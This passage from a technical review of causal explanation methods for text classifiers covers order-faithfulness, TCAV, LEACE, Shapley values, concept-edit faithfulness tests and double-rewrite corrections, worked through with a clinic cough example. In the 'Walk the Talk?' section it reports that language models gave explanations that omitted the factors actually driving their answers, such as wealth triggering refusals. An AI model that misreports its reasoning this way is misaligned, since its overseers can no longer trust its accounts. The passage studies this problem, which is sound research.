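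Swapping the signs repairs the proof, as does keeping the printed signs and basing the terms on C₁ = c₁′ and C₀ = 1. The theorem holds with either repair. One line of the printed derivation mentions C₀ = 1, so Gat and colleagues may have had the second version in mind at some point.

If C₁ and C₂ have equal effects, then d is 0, f′ is the same as f and nothing reverses. In that case, any nonzero shift works, because it makes the effects unequal while the method still scores them equally.

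The other gap matters to anyone who ranks concepts by the size of their effect and disregards the sign. Effects of −0.1 and 0.1 are equally large, so the example ends in a tie. Had the original effects been 0.5 and 0.1, cough would have ended at −0.3 and would still rank first by size. The remedy is to shift by the whole effect of C₁, which is 0.3 in the clinic, instead of by 2d. The model then becomes

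f′ = 0.2 + 0.1C₂ + 0.3C₀

and the cough has no effect whatsoever. A non-causal method would still rank it first.

### A model that responds to writing style

An ordinary text classifier can't compute f′, because C₀ is not in the text. Gat and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they give the model "oracle" access to C₀ to simplify the notation. They suggest that in practice C₀ might modify the text before it reaches the model, so that the model receives a version unavailable to the explanation method.

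There is a more natural way to meet this objection, which is to let the hidden cause leave a trace in the text that everyone can see. Suppose an infection makes people cough and also makes them write tersely, and that nobody else does either. Terse writing then stands in for C₀, and the model with the −0.1 effect becomes

f′ = 0.2 − 0.1 · (mentions a cough) + 0.1 · (mentions a fever) + 0.4 · (terse)

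The model responds to a message's style, and mentioning a cough slightly lowers the score. But the model scores messages that mention a cough 0.3 higher than the others, so an analyst who compares them will conclude that mentioning a cough raises the score.

This version also shows that the theorem doesn't need a second model. Suppose there is no infection, and coughing itself leaves people too tired to write at length. Style is then a mediator. Giving everyone a cough would make everyone terse, so the total effect of cough is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which is more than the effect of fever. If an infection instead causes both the cough and the style, the effect of cough is −0.1, which is less than the effect of fever. The model and the archive are the same in both cases, and only the arrows differ, as with the coughs and sore throats.

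The raw contrast also fails when cough and style match imperfectly, which is more realistic. Suppose a share q of coughers and a share 1 − q of the others write tersely. The raw contrast for cough is then −0.1 + 0.4(2q − 1), which exceeds the 0.1 for fever whenever q is above 75%. At q = 90% it is 0.22, while the true effect under the infection story is still −0.1.

Imperfect agreement does weaken the theorem in another way, because the archive would then contain some terse messages with no cough and some long messages with one. A more careful method could use these to separate the symptom from the style, and the definition allows this because the method can read the texts. The same archive makes every non-causal method fail only when the agreement is perfect.

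### Which methods the theorem covers

The theorem shows that failures exist, but not that a particular method fails on a particular data set. In the clinic, the raw contrast ranks the symptoms correctly in the original DGP and wrongly in the modified one, and a method that returned the opposite ranking would do the reverse. The proof shows that no method limited to the triples can get both right. "Slightly modified" also understates the change. The modified DGP has only one extra variable and two extra arrows, but in cases outside the archive the scores from f′ differ from those of f by 0.4.

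Gat and colleagues define a non-causal method as one that receives the recorded values of one concept at a time. The theorem doesn't apply to an analyst who scores the cough while holding recorded values of fever fixed, because she uses the values of both concepts. The definition excludes much of ordinary statistics, including the adjustment formula.

However, she does no better in the modified clinic. Gat and colleagues check only that the triples for each single concept keep the same distribution, but their construction also preserves the joint distribution of all the recorded concepts, the texts and the predictions. If the analyst compares patients who are alike in fever, she gets 0.3 for the cough in both clinics, which is wrong in the modified one. The proof therefore extends, with little extra work, to any method that computes its scores from the archive, whatever it adjusts for. The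 extended result closely resembles the causal hierarchy theorem, but it concerns the ranking of two concepts rather than the size of one effect.

Some methods avoid this problem by allowing the answer to remain open. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) proposes learning a causal graph over interpretable features and the model's output, while allowing for unmeasured common causes. The method looks for features that may affect the prediction. In the modified clinic, such a method can leave open whether the cough itself or a cause of the cough raises the score. Leaving this open doesn't count toward order-faithfulness, because that criterion assumes every change receives a score.

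The definition also leaves out any method that runs the model on new inputs or looks inside it. This is probably the most important gap in practice, because many popular explanation methods delete or replace words and observe how the prediction changes. In the version with the infection, one such test is enough to distinguish the model from f, because the model gives 0.1 to a long message that mentions a cough but no fever, whereas f would give it 0.5. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think these methods are unfaithful, though they may be for other reasons.

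### A causal graph, or good counterfactuals from any source

Gat and colleagues present the theorem as support for requiring a causal graph. They write that it holds for graphs of any complexity, as long as the effect is identifiable from the graph. But in the modified DGP in their proof, the effect of C₁ is not identifiable, even if the analyst has the correct graph and a record of C₀ for every patient. Both f and f′ fit this graph (f just doesn't use the arrow from C₀), and both produce the same archive, but the effect of cough is 0.3 for one and −0.1 for the other. The analyst can't determine which is right from the graph and the archive. She can't adjust for C₀ either, because among patients with the same value of C₀, either all cough or none do.

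The counterfactual method succeeds in this DGP because the definition supplies it with predictions for cases that the archive doesn't contain. So the theorem separates methods that have accurate counterfactuals from methods that have only observed data, regardless of whether they use a graph. The proof does not depend on where the counterfactuals come from. A nurse with years of experience might rewrite patients' messages very well without drawing a causal graph, and a simulator of the whole clinic would produce exact counterfactuals.

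The theorem also doesn't establish the abstract's claim that approximating counterfactuals "is required in order to construct faithful explanations". It shows that accurate counterfactuals are enough and that one class of alternatives sometimes fails, but it doesn't rule out other alternatives. For example, when an unseen infection caused both coughs and sore throats, the adjustment formula gave the correct effects without anyone writing a new message.

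Gat and colleagues could reply that adjustment approximates counterfactuals, since it in effect pairs each message with comparable messages that differ in the cough. Their definition allows this because almost any estimate that is right on average can count as an approximated counterfactual, but a definition that broad makes the claim nearly tautological.

A better argument for the graph is that it takes causal knowledge to meet the condition that errors average zero. In the version with the terse messages, a language model told to remove the cough from a message will probably keep the style. The estimated effect is then −0.1, which is correct if an infection makes people terse but wrong if coughing does. Writing the right message requires knowing whether the style would have changed along with the cough.

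The same difficulty arises with the sore throat. When GPT-4 rewrote the patient's message to estimate the total effect, it changed the description of the throat only some of the time. That may be acceptable, since a milder cough doesn't always mean a milder sore throat, but the description has to change about as often as the sore throat would in real patients. Gat and colleagues concede that language models may get this proportion wrong.

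In the earlier archive, where coughing caused sore throats, the total effects were 0.54 for cough and 0.40 for sore throat. Edits that changed cough but left sore throat unchanged would give cough an effect of 0.30, ranking it below sore throat. If the edits reflected a share s of the true change in sore throats, the estimate for cough would be 0.30 + 0.24s, which exceeds 0.40 only when s is above about 42%. A method that generates counterfactuals can therefore break order-faithfulness, as the raw contrast can, when the generated texts leave out enough of what the concept would have caused.

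Gat and colleagues suggest a possible solution: weighting each generated text by how likely the throat is to be sore given the cough. The archive contains these proportions, but they measure the cough's effect on the throat only if the arrow runs from the cough to the throat and nothing else connects the two.

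## How common explanation scores go wrong when concepts are correlated

Gat and colleagues' theorem does not cover explanation methods that use the model's internals or run it on new inputs. Small examples show how these methods can still attribute one concept's influence to another.

We can reuse the clinic's archive, where 80% of messages that mention a cough also mention a sore throat, against 20% of the others, and the model f = 0.2 + 0.3C + 0.4S. A second model, which responds only to sore throats, makes the errors easier to see:

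f = 0.2 + 0.7S

In this throat-only model, a cough has no direct effect. If coughing makes throats sore, a cough raises the share of sore throats by 60 percentage points, so its total effect is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If sore throats cause coughs, or an infection causes both, the cough's total effect is zero.

### Raw contrasts, probes and concept vectors

When a model simply adds up its concepts, as these two do, the raw contrast between messages with and without a cough equals the model's weight on cough plus 0.6 times its weight on sore throat, where 0.6 is the difference in how often coughers and non-coughers have sore throats. This gives 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the original model and 0 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for the throat-only model. Both figures are correct total effects if coughing makes throats sore. Otherwise the sore throat term is an error, and it accounts for all of the throat-only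 model's 0.42.

A probe can detect a concept that the model doesn't store. Suppose the throat-only model's activations record only whether a patient has a sore throat. A probe trained to detect coughs will learn to predict a cough whenever the throat is sore. It will be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, went a step further and measured how a model's output responds to a concept. Their method, TCAV, was designed with image classifiers in mind. To find out how much stripes matter to the label "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and records the activations that both sets produce in one layer of the network. She then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the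 concept activation vector, v, along which activations become more "striped". For each zebra picture x, she computes

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) stands for the picture's activations and h for the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra output. S(x) is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra output. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

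The error comes from the concept vector, which can also point towards a correlated concept. Suppose a layer of the throat-only model stores two numbers, C for cough and S for sore throat, but the model then uses only S. Messages that mention a cough average (1, 0.8) in this layer, and random messages average (0.5, 0.5). The direction from the random average to the cough average is (0.5, 0.3), which increases both C and S. If the analyst's classifier separates the two sets along this direction, a step in the "cough" direction raises the model's score for every message, and the TCAV score for cough is 1.0.

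In this example, a classifier could avoid the problem by relying on the first number alone. Real activations rarely track a concept so closely, so a classifier becomes more accurate by also using features that accompany the concept. Even a small weight on those features is enough to distort the TCAV score, because the score counts only the sign of S(x). Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that also accounts for its size.

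They also guard against meaningless vectors by retraining each one, typically 500 times, against different random pictures and keeping a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removes vectors that reflect chance, but the tilted vector would pass because sore throats accompany coughs in every run. Something similar appears in their own pictures. When they sorted images of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which they think may relate to ties or suits.

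One of their extensions does help. It trains the classifier on one concept against a related one, such as brown hair against black hair. Messages with a cough average (1, 0.8) and messages with a sore throat average (0.8, 1), so the direction from sore throat to cough is (0.2, −0.2). A step in this direction lowers the throat-only model's score, which correctly shows that a sore throat raises the score more than a cough does, but doesn't show that a cough has no effect.

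### Experiments with known effects

Goyal and colleagues tested the raw contrast and TCAV on images where they could change a concept directly and so compute its true effect. In the simplest test, each image shows one red or green bar, and a small network classifies the bar as horizontal or vertical. The concept is the bar's colour. The researchers varied how strongly colour correlated with orientation, trained a network on each version of the dataset, and measured how much each network's output changed when they recoloured the bars.

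| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Raw contrast | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row the network ignores colour, yet the raw contrast is 0.21. We can predict this figure without looking at the network. If the two kinds of bar are equally common, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so any network that recognises orientation perfectly will show a contrast of about 0.20.

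The TCAV column isn't on the same scale as the others. TCAV is a share of images, and in Kim and colleagues' test, 0.5 indicates no influence. A score of 0.76 is therefore a smaller error than it looks, though it still suggests an influence that doesn't exist. Kim and colleagues had reported that TCAV closely tracked an approximate ground truth in their own controlled experiment.

The pattern repeated on more complicated images. In one data set, each handwritten digit had a typical colour. As Goyal and colleagues loosened the link between digit and colour in seven steps, the true effect of colour fell from 0.094 to 0.058. The raw contrast stayed about 0.06 too high, so by the last step it was twice the true effect. For another data set, they pasted an object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these scenes because networks confuse them; when the scenes were easier to tell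 apart, the network ignored the object. When 60% of bathrooms and 40% of showers contained the object, its true effect was 0.13, the raw contrast was 0.23 and the TCAV score was 0.72.

Another test used photographs of celebrities, with blonde hair as the concept and a classifier that labels faces male or female. Nobody can compute the true effect for these photographs, so the test used a second image generator, StarGAN, to produce a reference value. When 99% of the women and half of the men were blonde, the reference value was 0.18 and the raw contrast was 0.38. This evidence is weaker because the reference value is an estimate.

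These experiments show that the raw contrast exaggerates a concept's effect, but they provide little evidence about whether it ranks effects correctly. In all three data sets with exact true effects, the raw contrast and the true effect put the networks in the same order. However, these comparisons are between networks, whereas order-faithfulness concerns two concept changes in the same model. The experiments also involve no mediators, because a bar's colour doesn't change its orientation, so they test only confounding.

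Goyal and colleagues proposed two generative models as a remedy, with mixed results. One generates pairs of images that differ only in the concept, and its estimates for the bars were close to the truth (in the last row, it estimated 0.59 and the true effect was 0.58). The other takes a real image and generates a counterpart with the concept changed. It estimated 0.30 in the last row, and 0.04 in the second row, where the true effect was 0.39. An analyst who had only that 0.04 estimate would have concluded that the network barely used colour.

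### Erasing a concept

A different approach is to remove a concept from the model's activations and see how the prediction changes. *LEACE* (2023) presents a widely used method of this kind, whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure. Its goal is that no linear classifier can detect the concept any better than by always giving the same answer. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the concept, or equivalently when every activation has zero covariance with the concept. LEACE then makes the smallest change that achieves this, as measured by the average squared distance:

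r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here x is a set of activations and E[X] is their average. W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Suppose we erase the cough from a layer that stores only C and S. The formula replaces C with 0.5 for everyone and S with S − 0.6(C − 0.5). S has to change because its average is 0.6 higher among coughers, and a classifier could use this difference to detect coughs. Erasure therefore has to subtract 0.3 from S for every cougher and add 0.3 for everyone else.

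A patient with both symptoms moves from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.7). Her score in the original model falls by 0.27, from 0.90 to 0.63. In the throat-only model it falls from 0.90 to 0.69, so the cough appears to account for 0.21 of a score that doesn't depend on it. If that model's layer stored only S, the error would be larger. Erasing the cough would replace every patient's S with 0.5, and her score would fall by 0.35, to the average of 0.55.

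LEACE makes the smallest change that meets its goal, but that goal is to remove correlation regardless of its cause. In the original model, erasure lowers every cougher's score by 0.27 and raises everyone else's by the same amount, which closes a gap of 0.54. This gap is the raw contrast, which equals the total effect only if coughing makes throats sore.

Less careful methods remove even more. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Erasing them with LEACE raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while SAL, an earlier method that doesn't adjust for correlations between activations, raised it to 3.24. Erasing random directions left the error at 0.69, so the damage came from removing something related to parts of speech. The paper reasonably concludes that using SAL alone would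 have led to an overestimate of their causal effect, but LEACE's own figure may also be an overestimate, to a lesser degree.

The paper's experiment on gender is similarly ambiguous. Erasing gender from the representations of short biographies reduced a profession classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The classifier may have relied on gender, but erasing gender probably also removed some legitimate evidence about profession, because many professions are mostly male or mostly female.

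A newer method, SPLINCE, protects some of the information correlated with the concept. It blocks linear detection of the concept while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). This helps when the analyst knows what to protect, but to decide whether erasing a cough should also affect the sore throat, she has to know whether the cough caused it.

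Erasure also requires defining what it means for a concept to be absent. Toker and colleagues applied LEACE only to their disease data, where a symptom can be missing. They considered it ill-defined for concepts such as gender and occupation, because changing nurse to teacher replaces one occupation with another rather than removing occupation. An employer who asks whether a female applicant would have scored higher as a man wants to compare two genders, but erasure compares her with an applicant whose gender is undetectable.

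The fit is imperfect even for symptoms. In the example, LEACE replaced the cough value with 0.5, the average over all patients. No patient in the archive has that value, and the resulting change is about half the size of the change from a cough to none.

### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed what are now called Shapley values, a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. When they are used to explain a model, the players are the features of one input, and the winnings are the difference between the model's score for that input and its average score. The patient with both symptoms scores 0.90 and the average is 0.55, so the remaining 0.35 is divided between her cough and her sore throat.

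The calculation reveals her symptoms one at a time. Write v(C) for the expected score when we know only about her cough, v(S) when we know only about her sore throat, v(∅) = 0.55 when we know nothing, and v(C, S) = 0.90 when we know both. Each symptom's contribution is the change in v when we reveal it, averaged over the possible orders. With two symptoms there are two orders, so the cough's value is

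φ(C) = ½[v(C) − v(∅)] + ½[v(C, S) − v(S)]

and the sore throat's value has the same form with C and S exchanged.

Shapley values always add up to the amount being divided. A feature that never changes v gets zero, features that always change v equally get equal values, and the values for a sum of games are the sums of the values for each game. No other rule has all four properties, which is a large part of the appeal of Shapley values. But these properties don't determine v. To compute v(C), we have to decide what to assume about the sore throat when we know only about the cough, and there are three common answers.

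Marginal sampling draws the unknown symptom from all patients. Half of them have a sore throat, so v(C) = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.70. Similarly, v(S) = 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.75.

Conditional sampling draws the unknown symptom's value from patients who share the known symptom. Of the patients who cough, 80% have a sore throat, so v(C) = 0.82. Of the patients with a sore throat, 80% also cough, so v(S) = 0.84.

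Causal sampling draws the unknown symptom from the distribution it would have if someone set the known one. If coughing causes sore throats, setting a cough gives v(C) = 0.82, but setting a sore throat doesn't change how common coughs are, so v(S) = 0.75. If sore throats cause coughs, v(C) = 0.70 and v(S) = 0.84. If an infection causes both, setting one symptom doesn't affect the other, so causal sampling gives the same values as marginal sampling.

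| Sampling of the unknown symptom | v(C) | v(S) | Value for cough | Value for sore throat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Conditional | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.165 | 0.185 |
| Causal, cough causes sore throat | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Causal, sore throat causes cough | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.105 | 0.245 |
| Causal, infection causes both | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

For example, the cough's value in the third row is ½(0.82 − 0.55) + ½(0.90 − 0.75) = 0.135 + 0.075 = 0.21.

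Marginal and conditional sampling rank the sore throat first whichever way the arrow points. If the cough causes sore throats, it has the larger total effect (0.54 against 0.40), and only causal sampling ranks it first. Causal sampling matches the order of the total effects under all three graphs, but it wouldn't always do so. A Shapley value also depends on how unusual the patient is. If nearly everyone had a cough, learning that she has one would hardly change the expected score, even if coughs had a strong effect on the score.

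In the throat-only model, conditional sampling gives v(C) = 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76 and v(S) = 0.90. The cough's value is then ½(0.76 − 0.55) + ½(0.90 − 0.90) = 0.105, although the model would give this patient the same score if her message didn't mention a cough. With marginal sampling, v(C) stays at 0.55, so the cough's value is zero. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether 0.105 is a mistake.

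### Inputs that anyone can set, or features with causes

The software package SHAP, introduced by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017, made Shapley values popular. Its theory required conditional sampling, which is hard to compute, so the software used marginal sampling as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation had been right all along and the theory wrong. They distinguish the true features of a person from the numbers that somebody enters into the model. A person's true features may cause one another, but the numbers don't, since anyone can type in a different value for one and leave the others alone. An intervention on some of the inputs therefore leaves the rest with their usual joint distribution:

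E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

Here Y is the model's output, X_T are the inputs we set and X_rest are the others. The right-hand side is marginal sampling. Its only assumption is that a model's inputs cause its output, which is uncontroversial.

Janzing and colleagues' main example resembles the throat-only model. Two features are always equal, both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half, and the model returns the first one. With conditional sampling, the second feature gets a value of 0.25 or −0.25 even though it has no influence on the output. They find this unacceptable in an explanation of what the algorithm does.

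They also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of people's movements, and found smaller errors with marginal sampling. As the correct value for each feature, they used the model's weight multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. These results add little to the argument, because marginal sampling computes that same value for a linear model, apart from sampling error. The patient's values fit this formula, since 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Someone who thinks a cough should get credit for the sore throat it causes would reject this definition of the correct value.

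In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) agree that v should describe an intervention, but they want the intervention to apply to features in the world. Marginal sampling captures only direct effects, so it gives no credit to a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that acts entirely through other features. They proposed causal sampling instead and showed how to split each value into direct and indirect parts. If coughing makes throats sore, the patient's cough has a value of 0.21, of which 0.15 is direct and 0.06 comes from the cough's effect on the throat.

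They illustrate this with a model trained to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather, comparing its predictions for 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13°C, and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Marginal values explain the two predictions in nearly the same way, attributing them mostly to temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December, and causal values reflect this by attributing the predictions partly to the season.

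That seems a more natural explanation of why people rented bicycles, but it may not be a better explanation of the model, because the model would make the same prediction for the same inputs whatever had caused them. Heskes and colleagues support their choice with psychological theories about how people attribute causes, and say user studies are still needed to confirm that their explanations suit practitioners.

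Janzing and colleagues want to measure the direct effect of each input, while Heskes and colleagues want something closer to each feature's total effect, so I would not call either side mistaken about the calculation. As a measure of total effect, the cough's score of 0.105 in the throat-only model is right if coughing makes throats sore and wrong otherwise. Conditional sampling gives 0.105 in either case.

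Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) also raise a practical objection in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, which is that marginal sampling can combine incompatible feature values. In census data, it may pair "never married" with "husband", and the model then scores a person who can't exist. The training data contains no such people, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. Janzing and colleagues could reply that these outputs are still facts about the algorithm, but those facts may never affect a real prediction.

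The argument from freely settable inputs fits a model that reads a table, where "cough" is a column, better than it fits a text classifier. A text classifier reads words and has no such column, so somebody has to write a message in which the cough is different. An editor who changes only the cough does roughly what Janzing and colleagues recommend, but she could also let the throat change, as GPT-4 did in its edits for the total effect.

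### Using partial causal knowledge

Few people could supply a complete causal graph for a table with hundreds of columns, so Frye and colleagues designed a method that works with partial causal knowledge. They drop the requirement that features which always change v equally get equal values, and average only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects. If coughing makes throats sore, the only order left for the patient is cough first, then sore throat. With conditional sampling, the cough gets 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27 and the sore throat gets 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. If sore throats cause coughing instead, the cough gets 0.06 and the sore throat gets 0.29.

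Adding causal order to Shapley values can change an explanation considerably. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They assumed only that age, sex, race and native country causally precede the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which in turn help predict income.

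Li and colleagues think it is unclear whether asymmetric values represent causal effects. In the clinic example, the answer depends on the causal graph. If the cough causes the sore throat and nothing else links them, the cough's 0.27 has a clear causal meaning: it is the change in the average score if everyone had a cough. The sore throat's 0.08 is only what remains after the cough's share is subtracted. If an infection causes both symptoms, neither comes before the other in the causal order, and the method returns the ordinary conditional values, which give the cough some credit for the infection's effects.

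Heskes and colleagues raise this objection and add another. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent features is present, and each is present half of the time. When the output is 1, each feature gets a value of 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 0.5, even if the first has no effect on the second. The causal values stay at 0.25 each.

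*shapr* (2025) describes a software package that offers both kinds of values. Both require the user to supply at least a partial causal ordering, but causal values also require her to state whether features she leaves unordered share a hidden cause or influence one another. In the bicycle example, Heskes and colleagues assumed that the weather variables influence one another, while admitting that they had no clear idea how those variables were related. For the clinic's patient, the cough gets a value of 0.15 if the unordered features share a hidden cause and 0.165 if they influence one another, and the archive is equally consistent with both assumptions.

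## Which explanations need no causal graph

Causal Shapley values require knowledge of how features affect one another. A sceptic can fairly ask why explaining a model should require this, since the prediction depends only on the text and not on what causes sore throats. Nobody can give a patient a cough to see what else changes, but anyone with access to a model can change its input, run it again and compare the outputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers can measure and manipulate every part of a deep learning model exactly, which nobody can do with weather or brains.

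### Changing the message or changing the patient

The message from the patient with both symptoms scores 0.9 under the model f = 0.2 + 0.3C + 0.4S. Running the model on an otherwise identical message that leaves out the cough gives 0.6, so the cough's direct effect on the score is 0.3, whatever caused her symptoms.

We can also ask how the model would have scored her if she had not had a cough. She might then not have had a sore throat either, and would have written a different message. Averaged over all patients, the answer comes from

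E[ f | do(C = c) ] = Σ_s P(S = s | do(C = c)) · f(c, s)

Querying the model gives every value of f(c, s). It can't reveal the other factor, the share of patients who would have a sore throat if somebody set whether they cough, because that is a fact about patients. For this model, the total effect of a cough is 0.3 + 0.4Δ, where Δ is the change that a cough causes in the share of patients with sore throats. In the archive, Δ is 0.6 if coughing makes throats sore and 0 if an infection causes both symptoms.

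Querying the model still removes part of the problem. An editor who sets the cough herself doesn't need to know why some patients cough and others don't, so only the arrows that leave the cough matter. But if she has to estimate Δ from the archive, the arrows into the cough also matter, because the cough and the sore throat may share a cause.

Which effect to measure depends on the purpose. A doctor needs the direct effect to know whether the classifier responded to the word "cough", while a hospital that wants to know how the classifier's predictions would shift if fewer patients coughed needs the total effect.

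### Editing one concept at a time

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used isolated edits to check whether language models accurately explain their own answers. In the opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else alone, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

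In the full method, a second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept replaced or removed. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version and measure the difference between the two distributions of answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A statistical model pools information across similar concepts to make these estimates less noisy. The researchers then correlate each concept's effect with how often the model's explanations mention it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations emphasise concepts in proportion to their effects.

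On 30 questions designed to elicit social bias, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The 90% intervals overlap too heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o) to establish that the oldest model gave the most faithful explanations. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was incompetent. All three models nearly always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. When the mention of wealth was removed, the question was no less ambiguous, but both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered their refusals, though their explanations cited only ambiguity.

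On 30 medical exam questions, the correlations were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one case, the statement that a patient was alert and oriented had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

Matton and colleagues draw a causal graph in which concepts may affect one another and share unobserved causes, but they don't need to know its arrows because they measure each concept's direct effect on the answer. They reason that an explanation should mention what influenced the answer directly. They assume instead that the concepts are disentangled, so an editor can change each one while holding the rest fixed.

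That assumption sometimes fails. In a question about a heart attack, GPT-4o listed "reason for the visit" and "symptoms" as separate concepts, but both referred to the same chest pain, sweating and nausea, so nobody could edit one and keep the other. The researchers found entangled concepts in two of the 15 questions they checked for each task. A similar problem arises if the clinic's patient writes that her cough has left her throat raw, since an editor can't delete the cough without deciding what to do about the throat.

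The editor also makes mistakes. In samples of 50 edited questions, the error rate was 6% for the social bias task and 10% for the medical one. In one question, a Black man fidgeted with his pockets and a White woman asked about prices. GPT-4o was supposed to swap their races but swapped their genders too, so any change in the answers could be due to either swap. Another edit deleted an ultrasound result but left a question about "this adnexal mass", which the text no longer mentioned.

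Even perfect edits can be misleading when several concepts carry the same information. One patient was "noted to be anorexic", called herself fat and refused meals. Removing the words about anorexia had an effect of at most 0.04 on any of the three models, though their explanations always cited the anorexia. Matton and colleagues suspect that the models inferred the disorder from the remaining clues.

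Suppose a different clinic model gives a score of 0.9 to any message that mentions a cough, a sore throat or both, and 0.2 to any other message. If a patient's message mentions both symptoms, removing either one leaves the score at 0.9, so each has a direct effect of zero, although together they raise the score by 0.7. The zeros are correct, but few doctors would accept "neither symptom mattered" as an explanation. Removing both symptoms at once would reveal their combined effect, and the researchers propose such joint edits for future work.

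### Correcting for imperfect rewrites

An editor's unwanted changes don't always average out, because a language model tends to make the same ones every time. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem in reward models, which score the responses of a language model so that developers can train it to produce better ones. Their solution is to rewrite twice. To measure the effect of an attribute on a response y that has it, they compute

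R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

where R is the reward and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y that gives the attribute the value w. The original response drops out of the comparison. Both remaining texts have been through the rewriter, so if it always corrects spelling, both have correct spelling.

They tested this on film reviews, with "starts with a vowel" as the attribute. This attribute should not affect a reward model's score, so the true effect is close to zero. The researchers added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. In one example, GPT-4o rewrote such a review to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos without being asked, which raised the reward from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two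 rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate and the raw contrast moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near it.

The correction also matters for real reward models, where the raw contrast gave much larger effects of response length than the double rewrite did. This suggests that their well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it.

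Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their influence on the reward must simply add to the influence of everything else. The second assumption would fail if, for example, typos made a reward model ignore the rest of the review. The method could then give the right effect for clean text but the wrong one for the original reviews.

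The direction matters in the example of the clinic's patient. Suppose a rewriter removes the sore throat from her message along with the cough, which lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2. If the second rewrite restores only the cough, the score rises to 0.5 and the double rewrite gives 0.3, the correct direct effect. But a language model that associates coughs with sore throats could easily restore both symptoms, which would return the score to 0.9 and make the estimate 0.7.

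But 0.7 is an error only if the analyst wants the direct effect. If coughing makes throats sore, 0.7 is a plausible figure for this patient's total effect. The method can't distinguish an unwanted change from a consequence of the cough, so an analyst who wants the total effect must already know which changes the cough causes.

Filtering the edits raises the same difficulty. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues reject a rewritten text if more than one or two other concepts have changed, a tolerance meant to allow for natural causal correlations. This suits their purpose of mapping how a model relates concepts to its prediction, but it would discard the right text if the target concept had three or four consequences.

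### Randomising the concepts

Auditors of hiring models often write the texts themselves. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) has language models evaluate fictitious candidates for 6,006 real job postings. Each posting has four pairs of candidates (24,024 pairs in total), and each pair has one candidate with a typically Black name and one with a typically White name. An extension compares male and female names within each racial group.

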